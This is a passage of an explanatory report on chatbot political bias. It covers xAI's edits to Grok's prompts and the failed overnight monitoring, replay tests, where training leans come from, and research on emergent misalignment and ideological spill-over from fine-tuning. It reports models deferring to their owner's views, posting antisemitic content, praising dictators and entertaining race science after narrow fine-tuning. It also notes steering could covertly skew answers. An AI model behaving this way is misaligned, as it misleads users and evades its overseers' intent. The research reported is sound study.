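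Willison doubted the obvious explanation, that Grok had a secret instruction to agree with its owner. Grok readily recited its system prompt, which included an instruction to search for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Neither the prompt nor Grok's description of its search tool mentioned Musk. Willison's best guess was that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for its own opinion because it had connected the facts that it was Grok, that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI.

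A small change in wording supported this. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran five searches and produced a table of arguments from both sides rather than the single word he had demanded. A general order to follow Musk would presumably have affected both questions, so Grok seems to have searched for Musk's views only when it had to give an opinion of its own.

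xAI confirmed most of this on 15 July. It said that Grok, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". The statement doesn't explain why the model thought it should align itself with the company. It may have inferred this from ordinary facts about employers and owners, as Willison's account implies, or something in post-training may have rewarded deference. The published prompts can't settle that.

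xAI's fix was to edit the system prompt again. Willison (2025) reproduced the new line, under which Grok's answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Two days earlier, xAI had added a note that looking to its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that xAI was working on a fix to the model itself.

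At the same time, xAI had to fix how Grok 4 answered when users asked for its surname. Grok has none, so it searched the web, found jokes about its failure the previous week and answered "MechaHitler" or something similar. xAI therefore instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and later added the words "even when asked".

### Replaying the old prompts

Because xAI had published its system prompts, The New York Times could test how much they affected Grok's answers. Using xAI's API, its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, under each historical prompt. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* and heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* describe the results.

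| Date (2025) | State of the instructions | What Grok answered |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Version published after the "white genocide" incident | Declined to say whether left or right had been more violent since 2016 |
| 6 July | xAI had encouraged "politically incorrect" claims | Associated the left with more violent incidents |
| 8 July | xAI withdrew that encouragement after the Hitler posts | Moved sharply left overall; said there were "potentially infinite" genders |
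| 11 July | xAI had asked for more independence and less trust in mainstream media | Moved right again; said there were two genders |

On 15 July, xAI restored an earlier prompt that encouraged politically incorrect answers. Grok's politics had changed direction repeatedly within ten days, much faster than any company could retrain a large model.

The overall result was more mixed than the table suggests. According to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025), by 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, chiefly those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third of the questions, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left. The Decoder's summary describes Grok as "still" leaning left on social subjects, which suggests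 that those answers hadn't changed, whereas the Times reports that they moved in the direction Musk was complaining about.

With 41 questions, "more than half" means at least 21 answers moved right, and "about a third" means roughly 14 moved left. If each moved by one step, 35 answers would have changed, but the net shift would be only seven steps to the right, or about 0.17 of a step per question. Anyone who looked only at the average would miss most of the edits' effect.

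xAI could change a particular answer when Musk wanted it changed. After Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of his own preoccupations, WUSF (2025) reported. Changing a whole outlook is harder, because a phrase like "politically incorrect" doesn't name a position on abortion or taxes. The model has to work out what the phrase implies for each question, using associations it learned in training. An instruction to think independently is vaguer still, and could lead a model away from either party's line. A pseudonymous AI developer known as Roon, whom Mowshowitz quoted, said that prompts are a poor way to alter a deeply ingrained worldview, and that a model pushed this way becomes a "bundle of internal contradictions". Answers that move right on taxes and left on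 abortion fit that description rather well.

The Times also tested the version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concluded that the slant of the public version resulted from deliberate editorial choices. That is hard to dispute for the rightward answers on government and the economy, but the leftward answers can hardly have been deliberate, given what Musk had said he wanted.

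The test's forty-one survey questions are a small sample of what people ask, and a replay through the API leaves out the surrounding thread, which mattered a great deal on 8 July. The test also depends on xAI's published prompts, which did not include the instructions that xAI blamed for the Hitler posts.

### Whether xAI's remedies held

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, to stop employees from editing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The 7 July incident tested all three promises within two months.

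Access to the prompt made outside scrutiny much easier. In February, when users could view the prompt but xAI had not yet published it, they spotted the offending line and xAI deleted it. By July xAI had published the files, so journalists could report the new instructions about the media almost at once, and the Times could run its experiment. Few of xAI's rivals disclosed as much.

xAI updated its public prompt files by hand, and Willison judged that process "clearly not adequate" after the company blamed instructions that had never appeared in those files. He wanted xAI to publish each new prompt to GitHub automatically when it went into service. But xAI said separate software had added the old instructions on the way to the model, so an automatic copy of the official file might not have shown them. To catch such additions, xAI would have to publish the complete text that the model receives.

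Review seems to have worked somewhat better against the problem it was meant for, unauthorized changes by employees. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person responsible in May had got around xAI's existing review process. xAI did not blame a rogue employee for either of the July failures. However, the rule does not constrain an owner who promises a fix by morning, and it covers who approved a change rather than what the change will do. xAI revised Grok's instructions at least four times between 6 and 15 July, so reviewers could hardly have learned much about the effects of one version before the next replaced it.

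The monitoring did worse, as the promised round-the-clock team did not stop the posts overnight. By xAI's timeline, the old instructions went live at 11 p.m. and staff noticed the bad replies "on the morning of July 8". Even if they noticed only at noon, they took more than three hours to switch the account off. xAI responded with further monitoring and pre-release checks, and reran the threads that had triggered the bad replies. Those reruns would detect the same failure if it came back, but they are less likely to detect a new one.

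The instructions that followed the incident were more careful but kept the same general direction. They still encouraged Grok to make politically incorrect claims, now with "empirical evidence", and required it to assume bias in posts on X as well as in the media. If a user tried to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question, Grok could ignore the demanded format and give a non-partisan answer, according to the text quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

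By 2026, xAI was advertising Grok's answers to forced yes-or-no questions. In late February, Musk praised Grok 4.20 as the only AI that "doesn't equivocate" about whether America is on stolen land. Grok had answered "No", while ChatGPT and Claude had said yes and Gemini had called the matter complex. In similar posts, Grok answered "No" when asked whether Trump is racist and "Yes" when asked whether he was right to strike Iran. An xAI spokesperson called Grok "the only non-woke AI in existence" (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). xAI may have dropped the instruction that let Grok ignore forced formats, or it may have changed the model's training. The screenshots can't show which, and because they were chosen for promotion, they are weak evidence of how Grok usually answers.

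Grok's design had also changed by then. An unofficial copy of a Grok 4.2 prompt dated 17 February 2026, collected by elifuzz, describes Grok as the leader of a team of AI agents that confer before it writes the final answer. All of them receive the same prompt. If the copy is genuine, a badly worded political instruction would affect every agent, and they could not be relied on to correct one another.

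The latest doubt about hidden instructions dates from October 2026. Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, tested which candidates chatbots recommended in the US midterm elections. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026), the researchers found that a request to Grok 4.7 through the API carried about 1,240 extra tokens (the word fragments that models process). They could neither see nor remove these tokens, which are enough for roughly 900 English words. In 2025, Grok had been available through the API without xAI's political instructions.

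The extra text may just be a harmless technical description of Grok's search tools. But in this test, Grok recommended the Republican in most races when it had web access. Without access, it refused to choose in 27 of 30 races and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that Grok's search terms and sources largely determined its recommendations. A hidden line about which sources to trust could therefore affect many answers, and people outside xAI couldn't read it, though they can count the hidden tokens.

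## Training: where the usual lean comes from and how developers shift it

Without xAI's political instructions, Grok answered much like ChatGPT and Gemini. A model's default lean, the political direction of its answers when nobody has asked for one, comes from training, and in most models it is to the left. *The Hidden Bias* (Löhr, Yuan and Färber, 2025) tested eight models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek on the Political Compass, a questionnaire with an economic and a social scale. All eight scored as economically left-wing and socially libertarian. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) put 46 policy questions from a large survey of American voters to 41 models, and every model's answers placed it on the Democratic side.

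Rival companies in countries with very different politics are unlikely to have all deliberately given their chatbots the same lean. But they collect much of the same web text, use similar post-training methods, and sometimes train on the output of one another's chatbots.

### The text models learn from

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for the lean in the training text itself. They sampled documents from developers' published collections and used language models to sort them into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Well over 90% were neutral. In the text for initial training, left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones. The sorting missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

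For eight policy areas, such as migration and welfare, the researchers then compared the balance of opinion in each collection with the answers of the models trained on it. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. OLMo 3, an open model whose makers publish its training data, already leaned the same way before post-training, but less strongly. The balance of opinion was also very similar across the collections, which would help explain why models from different companies give similar answers. As Ceron and colleagues acknowledge, a correlation doesn't show that adding right-leaning documents would move a model to the right by a similar amount.

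Some older evidence supports the same explanation. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) found that the BERT family of models, for which books were an important source, was more socially conservative than the GPT family, which learned mainly from the web. The paper suggests that modern web text is more liberal than older books. The two families differ in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

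### Before and after post-training

Text does not seem to be the whole explanation, because Aldahoul and colleagues found that three downloadable models leaned further left after post-training than before it. They tested Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where Americans who call themselves strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. On the 2022 survey questions, the Falcon and Qwen base models (the versions before post-training) scored near the centre and Llama's scored −1.73. After post-training, all three scored around −2.75, a leftward shift of 3.4 points for Qwen and 1.0 for Llama.

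Base models are hard to test. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) found that their answers looked politically neutral but were often incoherent, and incoherent answers tend to average out near the centre. A lean learned from web text could therefore stay hidden until post-training teaches the model to answer coherently. Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose whichever option came first. The other three mostly kept their answers when the options were reversed, so they weren't choosing mainly by position. But a model inclined to answer "Support" to everything would also pass this check and could still score near the centre.

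Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, let the model write freely and got a very different result. She gave Llama 3.1 8B the openings of 84 sentences, many of them political, before and after post-training. The base model's completions leaned right on some issues and left on others. One continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while another supported making abortion access a right. After post-training, the completions described the Medicare proposal neutrally and listed arguments for and against abortion access. Tam argues that the left lean in other studies may come from questionnaires that force a choice.

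The two findings are compatible because post-training can teach a model to avoid taking sides and also affect which side it takes when it has to. Tam, who tested one small model, had earlier used tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in its internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic language. That direction was still there after post-training, but it no longer made the model's text partisan in ordinary use. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) tried removing such a direction. The answer about raising the minimum wage became balanced, but those about repealing Obamacare and packing the Supreme Court still leaned left, so the lean is probably not stored in any one place.

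Post-training has several stages, and the first may matter most. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly tested Llama and Qwen models during training on subjects such as immigration. The sample answers that a model imitates in the first stage largely set its stances, often very early. Samples from people's conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 made a small Llama model much more neutral on immigration, while samples meant to teach general task-following made the same model more supportive of it. A developer who trains a model on another chatbot's answers can therefore copy that chatbot's political stances without discussing politics.

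The later stage, in which the model learns from choices between pairs of answers, usually had less effect. The preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets tended to take the same political position, so the choice between them taught the model little about politics. But on climate change, one training method raised the average probability of a supportive answer by 27 percentage points.

Post-training can also produce a lean that has nothing to do with left and right. *It's the humans, not the data* gave models invented disputes between two countries and asked which side had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China before post-training and favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. In six of the seven model families, post-training moved the answers in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country or region. Six out of seven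 could be chance, but the change in Qwen is too big to dismiss. The experiment compared models only before and after all of post-training, so it can't show that human raters were responsible, despite the paper's title.

### Kindness, caution and truth

Raters could still push a model to the left without meaning to. When choosing between two answers about cutting welfare, they may prefer the one that sounds kinder to the people affected, and over many such choices the model could learn the preferred answers' politics along with their tone. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further, claiming that training a model to be harmless and honest must make it lean left. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) suggests that raters may apply the norms of their own culture or choose what they think their employer wants.

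The best evidence on ratings comes from reward models, which learn from raters' choices to predict which answer people would prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, gave three publicly available reward models 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, although they scored the right-leaning ones higher on taxes. Something in the rating process therefore rewards left-leaning answers. The ratings combine judgments of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, so nobody can tell from them whether kindness is the reason. Caution alone is a poor explanation, since the cautious models in Tam's and Bhatia's experiments became more neutral.

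Another theory is that the truth leans left, and that models rewarded for accuracy follow it. Fulay and colleagues tested this by training new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using four sets of everyday and scientific facts from which they had removed the few political examples. In 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the resulting model still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. A style of wording shared by true and left-leaning statements seemed to explain the result for one dataset but not for the other three.

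This surprising result doesn't show that left-wing opinions are truer. The models' preference for left-wing views was strongest on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, and it reversed on taxes and the death penalty. All the models also started from base models trained on web text, so training on facts may have brought out political associations they had already learned. Fulay and colleagues did not settle on a cause.

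### Bigger models

In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) found that larger models lean further left. They had seven open models answer the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, a quiz from Germany's federal agency for civic education that matches voters with parties. They used each model's agreement with the parties to construct an imaginary parliament and measured how far left of centre it sat. The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) averaged 9% of the way from the centre to the far-left end of the scale. The 32-billion-parameter models averaged 14%, and the largest 22%.

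Seven models are too few to settle the matter, particularly when they also differ in age and training. Fulay and colleagues have better evidence because their models of different sizes were trained on the same text, and the larger ones again usually leaned further left. But Aldahoul and colleagues found the opposite at the extremes. When they had models vote on bills as if they were members of Congress, Llama 3.2 1B, by far the smallest in the sample, was among the most liberal, and GPT-5.4 was among the most conservative. Size alone is probably not a cause. A larger model may learn the associations in its training data more thoroughly, whatever they are.

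### Grok as a test case

xAI launched Grok in late 2023 as Musk's alternative to chatbots he considered "woke", and it leaned left anyway. Musk blamed the web text it had learned from. More than a year later, Grok 3 still disappointed him, and commentators argued about what had gone wrong. Some called it a plain alignment failure, since xAI had set out to build a chatbot with different politics and had not managed to overcome what the model learned from the internet.

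Others doubted that xAI had tried. They suspected that Musk assumed rival companies had deliberately trained left-wing opinions into their models, so he expected his own chatbot to be neutral if his staff left those opinions out. On this account, xAI used the same post-training as the rest of the industry, and its model ended up with the same lean. These people were guessing and had no inside information.

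The research supports the guess more than the charge of failure. Standard post-training seems to produce the lean without any political instruction, and Grok's training text probably included a lot of other chatbots' output. Changing a model's general outlook is not especially hard. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports that David Rozado, a researcher who tests chatbots' politics, moved models to arbitrary points on the political spectrum with light fine-tuning. xAI could presumably have done something similar. Changing Grok's view of Musk's accuracy would have been harder, because a model with access to the news will keep receiving evidence on the subject.

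xAI has since moved Grok some way. In Aldahoul and colleagues' tests, which include models from 2026, Grok models were on average the most conservative, although they too were on the Democratic side of the voter scale. Whichever side was right about the early versions, their lean can't have been what the owner wanted.

### Training a model to be neutral

OpenAI and Anthropic both train against the lean and have published their aims. OpenAI's standard is that ChatGPT should be "objective by default, with the user in control". To measure this, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, each approached from five political angles. The questions about the US border with Mexico include a complaint about "racist border militarization", a claim that the country is "being invaded", and a neutral question about security, humanitarian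 concerns and the economy. ChatGPT may adapt its tone to the user, but its facts, reasoning and coverage should not depend on the user's politics.

OpenAI's political bias test covers five failures. The model can dismiss the user's view, amplify it, present a political opinion as its own, cover only one side, or refuse to answer without a good reason. An LLM grader, a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria, checks for each failure. OpenAI says it built the test to evaluate and train its models, but doesn't explain how it uses the scores in training. OpenAI found that angry liberal questions biased its models' answers more than angry conservative ones did. The grader is also an OpenAI model, so it may miss a slant that it shares.

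The character traits Anthropic has used to train Claude since early 2024 are written in the first person, and one begins "I try to discuss political topics as objectively and fairly as possible". Anthropic trains Claude on these traits through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. An answer scores higher the more closely it matches the trait. If Claude writes two replies to a question about gun control, one that argues for a ban and one that explains both sides, the second scores higher. After many such comparisons, Claude explains both sides without being told to. Anthropic doesn't say who or what judges how closely an answer matches the trait.

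The traits also involve political decisions. One is for Claude to respect traditional values and institutions as well as progressive views. Another is for it to withhold its opinion on subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration, and Anthropic had to choose which subjects to include. The company calls the process experimental and says Claude can still depart from its guidelines.

It is unclear how much this training changes a model's political lean. In Aldahoul and colleagues' forced-choice survey, two recent Claude models were among the three most conservative in the sample, possibly because of their character training. They were still only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. As with Tam's Llama, a model that sounds balanced may not give a centrist answer when it has to choose.

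### The language of the question

The user can also change a trained model's stance, sometimes without intending to. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, including Kashmir, Crimea and the Arab Spring. They used five prompting strategies: asking directly, adding an argument against the model's first answer, giving arguments for both sides, reversing the wording of the question, and translating it into a local language.

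Translation changed the most stances, but only if we exclude the two models that could not answer the translated questions. Among the other seven, it changed 30 stances, compared with 27 for an opposing argument, 25 for arguments on both sides and 15 for reversed wording. This lead is hard to interpret. Translation had fewer opportunities to change a stance because it applied to only 18 of the issues. But it had two chances on disputes between countries with different languages, because the researchers tried both languages and counted a change in either. The individual cases are more persuasive than the totals. For example, GPT-4o-mini supported Greece's claim to the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish.

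In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, none of the strategies changed the model's stance. Grok-3-mini's stance changed on only five issues, the fewest of any model, while Mistral-7B's changed on 19. When asked directly, DeepSeek supported the Chinese government's position on all five questions about China, and most of the other models opposed that position.

Löhr and colleagues found that the language of a question could affect a chatbot's political answers more than telling it who to answer as. Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers hardly changed when they told it in English to answer as a French speaker, but when they asked the questions in French, its answers moved clearly to the right on economics and towards authority on social issues.

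Alali and colleagues infer from the effect of language that the stances come from the initial training text, since Greek and Turkish websites describe the Aegean differently. That is plausible, but post-training can also leave a bias that appears in only one language. In *It's the humans, not the data*, the post-trained model from the French company Mistral favoured France when questioned in French and disfavoured it when questioned in English. The size of that difference is unreliable because the model often avoided the two permitted answers in English. Across all seven model families, switching from English to Chinese had about the same average effect before and after post-training, which is what we would expect if much of the effect came from the initial training text.

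### Steering the model from inside

If a model's politics depend on the language, a correction that works in English may not work in Urdu. Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, tried to solve this by changing the model's internal activity while it writes. At each step, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers compare these lists for politically opposed statements to find the direction that corresponds to a lean. Because this direction differs between languages, they first rotate each language's representations to match those of English. The model can then use a single correction for all of them:

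h′ = h − γv

Here h is the original list of numbers, v is the direction of the lean and γ is the strength of the correction. The correction gets weaker as the model becomes less certain about its next word. If u measures that uncertainty from 0 to 1, then γ = γₘₐₓ(1 − u), where γₘₐₓ is the largest correction allowed. The model gets 80% of the full correction at an uncertainty of 0.2 and 10% at 0.9. This is meant to correct confident, one-sided answers strongly and leave hesitant ones mostly unchanged.

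In tests on two models of about 7 billion parameters, the method moved answers in most languages close to the centre of the Political Compass, with little loss of quality on an automatic measure. But answers at the centre of a questionnaire are not necessarily fair, and using English as the reference could carry an English-language bias into the other languages. No evidence yet shows that the method works on the much larger models most people use. A developer could presumably also reverse the correction to push answers in every language towards a chosen political leaning, without leaving an altered prompt for users to find.

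### A lean as evidence of intention

A chatbot's left-leaning answers are weak evidence that its developer wanted them, though critics often treat them as proof. Much the same lean has appeared in models from companies that want a left-leaning model, companies that want a neutral one, and a company whose owner wanted neither a left-leaning model nor a timid one. Because the lean is about equally likely under each of these aims, we can't infer a developer's aim from it.

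Departures from the usual lean are more informative. DeepSeek's defence of the Chinese government and Qwen's preference for China after post-training are harder to attribute to web text that all developers share. But a model can pick up a national bias from raters or sample answers without its developer intending it. Written instructions, training targets and sudden changes between versions are better evidence of what a company wanted.

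Once a company has measured a political lean in its model and knows how to reduce it, leaving it there is a choice, even if the lean was originally unintended. Meta now says that all leading models have historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and OpenAI and Anthropic regularly test for slant.

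## How training on political views changes unrelated behaviour

A little fine-tuning is enough to shift a model's politics, but it can also change the model's answers to questions unrelated to the training examples. A developer who trains a chatbot to be friendlier to free markets may also make it harsher on crime and more willing to entertain race science. If so, political tuning affects a model's reliability as well as its fairness.

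### Learning a character

This line of research began in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when people asked it about unrelated topics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of the answers to a wider set of 48. When Betley's team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

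The leading explanation is that the model learns a character rather than a fact. In initial training, it learns from text by and about all kinds of people to imitate swindlers and villains as well as helpful experts. A malicious programmer would write sabotaged code without a warning. Fine-tuning on such code makes the model more likely to produce it, and one easy way to do this is to strengthen the malicious character as a whole, including its opinions about dictators.

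Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found good evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. It was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed them. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some models that the team had rewarded for giving bad advice.

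Nadaf tested the idea on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, by blocking a set of persona-related directions in its internal activity throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. But blocking the persona-related directions also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training examples, so it may have stopped much more than the persona. Nadaf also could not reproduce the security-course result in the model's written answers. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the same code with an educational purpose. The evidence that personas are involved is therefore stronger than the evidence that a model infers the intentions behind its training data.

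Training on political opinions could plausibly have the same effect, because people's opinions on different issues are correlated. People who write in favour of low taxes are also more likely to write against environmental regulation, and a model trained on text from millions of them will have learned the connection.

### Two hundred answers about economics

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) tested whether respectable opinions spread like this. The paper calls the result ideological generalisation, the spread of a political slant from the subject of the fine-tuning data to unrelated subjects.

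The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers. For the main experiment, they wrote 200 technical questions about economics and had Anthropic's Claude answer each one as a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced economist. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning economist prefers low rates and taxes on consumption, the left-leaning one wants to tax capital and wealth, and the balanced one weighs efficiency against fairness. The answers all read like a dry textbook and mention no parties or politicians. Every set passed OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data.

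The researchers then questioned the three resulting models (Econ-Right, Econ-Left and Econ-Balanced) about ten other subjects, including criminal justice, health and history before 1900. An LLM grader scored each answer from 0, strongly right-leaning, to 1, strongly left-leaning. The ideological shift on a question is the mean lean after training minus the mean lean before:

Δ(p) = s̄(p, after) − s̄(p, before)

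Here p is the question and s̄ is the average score over repeated answers to it. A negative shift is a move to the right. On criminal justice, for example, GPT-4.1 scored about 0.65 before fine-tuning and Econ-Right scored about 0.33, a shift of −0.32.

Graham and colleagues use "breadth" for the range of subjects on which a model shifts. Econ-Right and Econ-Left both shifted on all ten subjects, by an average of 0.20 in the expected direction. Their answers also moved on everyday matters such as work and consumer preferences. Their answers about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly moved (−0.02 and +0.05), so the training had not simply given the models strong opinions about everything.

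The training also slightly changed how often the models chose left or right in the literal sense. Across 160 questions, such as which way to turn at a fork, the original model picked the "right" option (right, clockwise, starboard or east) 47% of the time, compared with 54% for Econ-Right and 42% for Econ-Left. The choice between east and west did not change, which suggests that the effect is mostly word association.

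Few companies would fine-tune a model on academic economics, so the team also built training sets that a business might use. One had 62 practical questions, such as whether to issue bonds or borrow from a bank. Training on right-leaning or left-leaning answers to these questions shifted the model about three-quarters as far as the academic versions did. Another set had 50 pieces of workplace advice in the style of a diversity-minded HR consultant, such as a warning that compulsory office attendance burdens carers and disabled employees. It moved the model about 90% as far left as Econ-Left did, though an employer who trained a staff helpline on such material would probably not expect this to change its answers on criminal justice.

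The shift doesn't seem to depend on the grader, since grading with three other models gave much the same pattern. The researchers also had the models choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to 159 questions, which requires no grader. The original GPT-4.1 chose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time, Econ-Right 42% and Econ-Left 86%. In the first version of this test, the right-leaning answer always came first, and Econ-Right strongly tended to choose whichever answer came first. Averaging over both orders reduced its shift from 38 percentage points to 27, which is still large.

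The replication on Google's Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, was weaker. Econ-Left shifted by +0.09 and Econ-Right by only −0.04. The balanced answers moved Gemma by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning ones did, so on this measure the right-wing content had no additional effect. The right-leaning set did have a larger effect on forced choices, where Gemma picked left-leaning answers 39% of the time before training, 32% after the balanced set and 21% after the right-leaning set. GPT-4.1 also moved slightly to the right after balanced training. Graham and colleagues suggest that balanced economics is still right-leaning compared with what the model would otherwise write. That is plausible given the usual default lean, and it means that developers who train a model to be balanced on one subject should expect some movement on others too.

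A common precaution is to mix ordinary material into the training set. The researchers added 200 neutral examples, mostly programming and everyday how-to questions, to each set of 200 economics answers. Econ-Right's average shift nearly vanished, from −0.20 to −0.02, and remained reliable only on the environment and on science and technology. Econ-Left kept half of its shift, +0.10, and still leaned further left on all ten subjects. This is probably because GPT-4.1 already leaned left, so the neutral examples weakened training against that lean more than training that reinforced it. If so, attempts to correct a left-leaning model with a few right-leaning examples will be fragile, and an accidental shift to the left will be harder to dilute.

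### Extreme answers and the balanced control

Some of the fine-tuned models' answers went far beyond their training data. When asked only what it thought about Black people, Econ-Right answered that the remaining disparities were mainly due to differences in skills and preferences. A conversational version of the same model attributed most of the gap between Black and White IQ scores to individual genetic differences. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, Econ-Left argued that redistributing power usually requires violence or a credible threat of it. The original GPT-4.1 mostly avoided extreme answers to the same prompts, even though many of them invite such answers and a persuasive case for revolution is partly what the user asked for.

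To measure this, the team wrote 85 questions that probe hard-right views, such as race science and antisemitism, and 85 that probe hard-left ones, such as revolutionary violence and the denial of communist atrocities. An LLM grader scored the answers from 0 (no extreme content) to 1. The table gives these scores beside each model's average shift over the ten subjects. The last two models were trained on 100 short answers about musical taste, which expressed a preference for country music in one set and for hip-hop, pop and indie in the other.

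| Fine-tuning data for GPT-4.1 | Average shift | Hard-right questions | Hard-left questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | −0.20 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | −0.05 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.20 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Right-coded music | −0.22 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Left-coded music | +0.15 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Training on right-leaning economics tripled the score on the hard-right questions, but so did training on balanced economics. Econ-Right also scored slightly higher on the hard-left questions than on the hard-right ones, so the training did not only make it more right-wing. When the team reran the hard-right questions with five answers each instead of three, the original model scored 0.14, Econ-Balanced 0.29 and Econ-Right 0.40. The right-leaning content therefore makes a difference, but more than half of the increase also appears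 when the content is balanced.

Part of the increase may come from the academic style, since a model that treats every question as a research topic will discuss a racist premise instead of rejecting it. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's earlier safety training, whatever the new examples contain. Neither effect explains the whole increase, because Econ-Balanced still scored 0.22 on the hard-right questions after the researchers rewrote its answers in a chatty tone, and a model that learned accurate food-safety advice in a scientific style scored only 0.15.

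The country-music model is the most alarming case, as it repeated antisemitic claims about Jewish power in the tests. Its training answers were short and opinionated, such as "Country every time", so it may have learned a blunt, contrarian manner along with the politics. The hip-hop model's answers were just as blunt, and it also became more extreme on both sets of questions, though much less so on the hard-right set.

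Political training had little effect on maths. The original model solved 94.6% of a standard set of school problems, and all the politically trained models scored within one percentage point of that. Results were less consistent on 40 prompts in which users described dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy. The grader gave the original model 0.74 for pushing back, where 1 is full resistance. Econ-Right rose to 0.82, the model trained on left-leaning business advice hardly changed at 0.73, and its right-leaning counterpart fell to 0.51. That fall is worrying, but the results don't show a pattern across the models.

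Each of the 22 GPT-4.1 models seems to come from a single training run, so the published confidence intervals cover variation between questions but not between runs. Graham and colleagues also chose the test subjects by hand, tried only one precaution, and did not test reasoning models or reinforcement learning. They say the cause of the effect is unknown. The answers look at least partly like those of a character. Econ-Right, for example, engages with race science when a question is phrased academically but resists conspiracy theories, as a right-leaning professor might.

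### Examples in a prompt, examples in training

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, whereas a system prompt does not. Graham and colleagues compared fine-tuning with few-shot prompting, in which they put five of the training examples in the original GPT-4.1's system prompt and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They use "amplification" to mean the difference between the fine-tuned model's shift and the prompted model's.

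On new economics questions, the prompt reproduced most of the effect of training. With the right-leaning examples, it produced a shift of −0.21, compared with −0.26 from fine-tuning. On other subjects, the right-leaning prompt had almost no consistent effect. It moved answers about criminal justice 0.11 to the left, while fine-tuning moved them 0.31 to the right.

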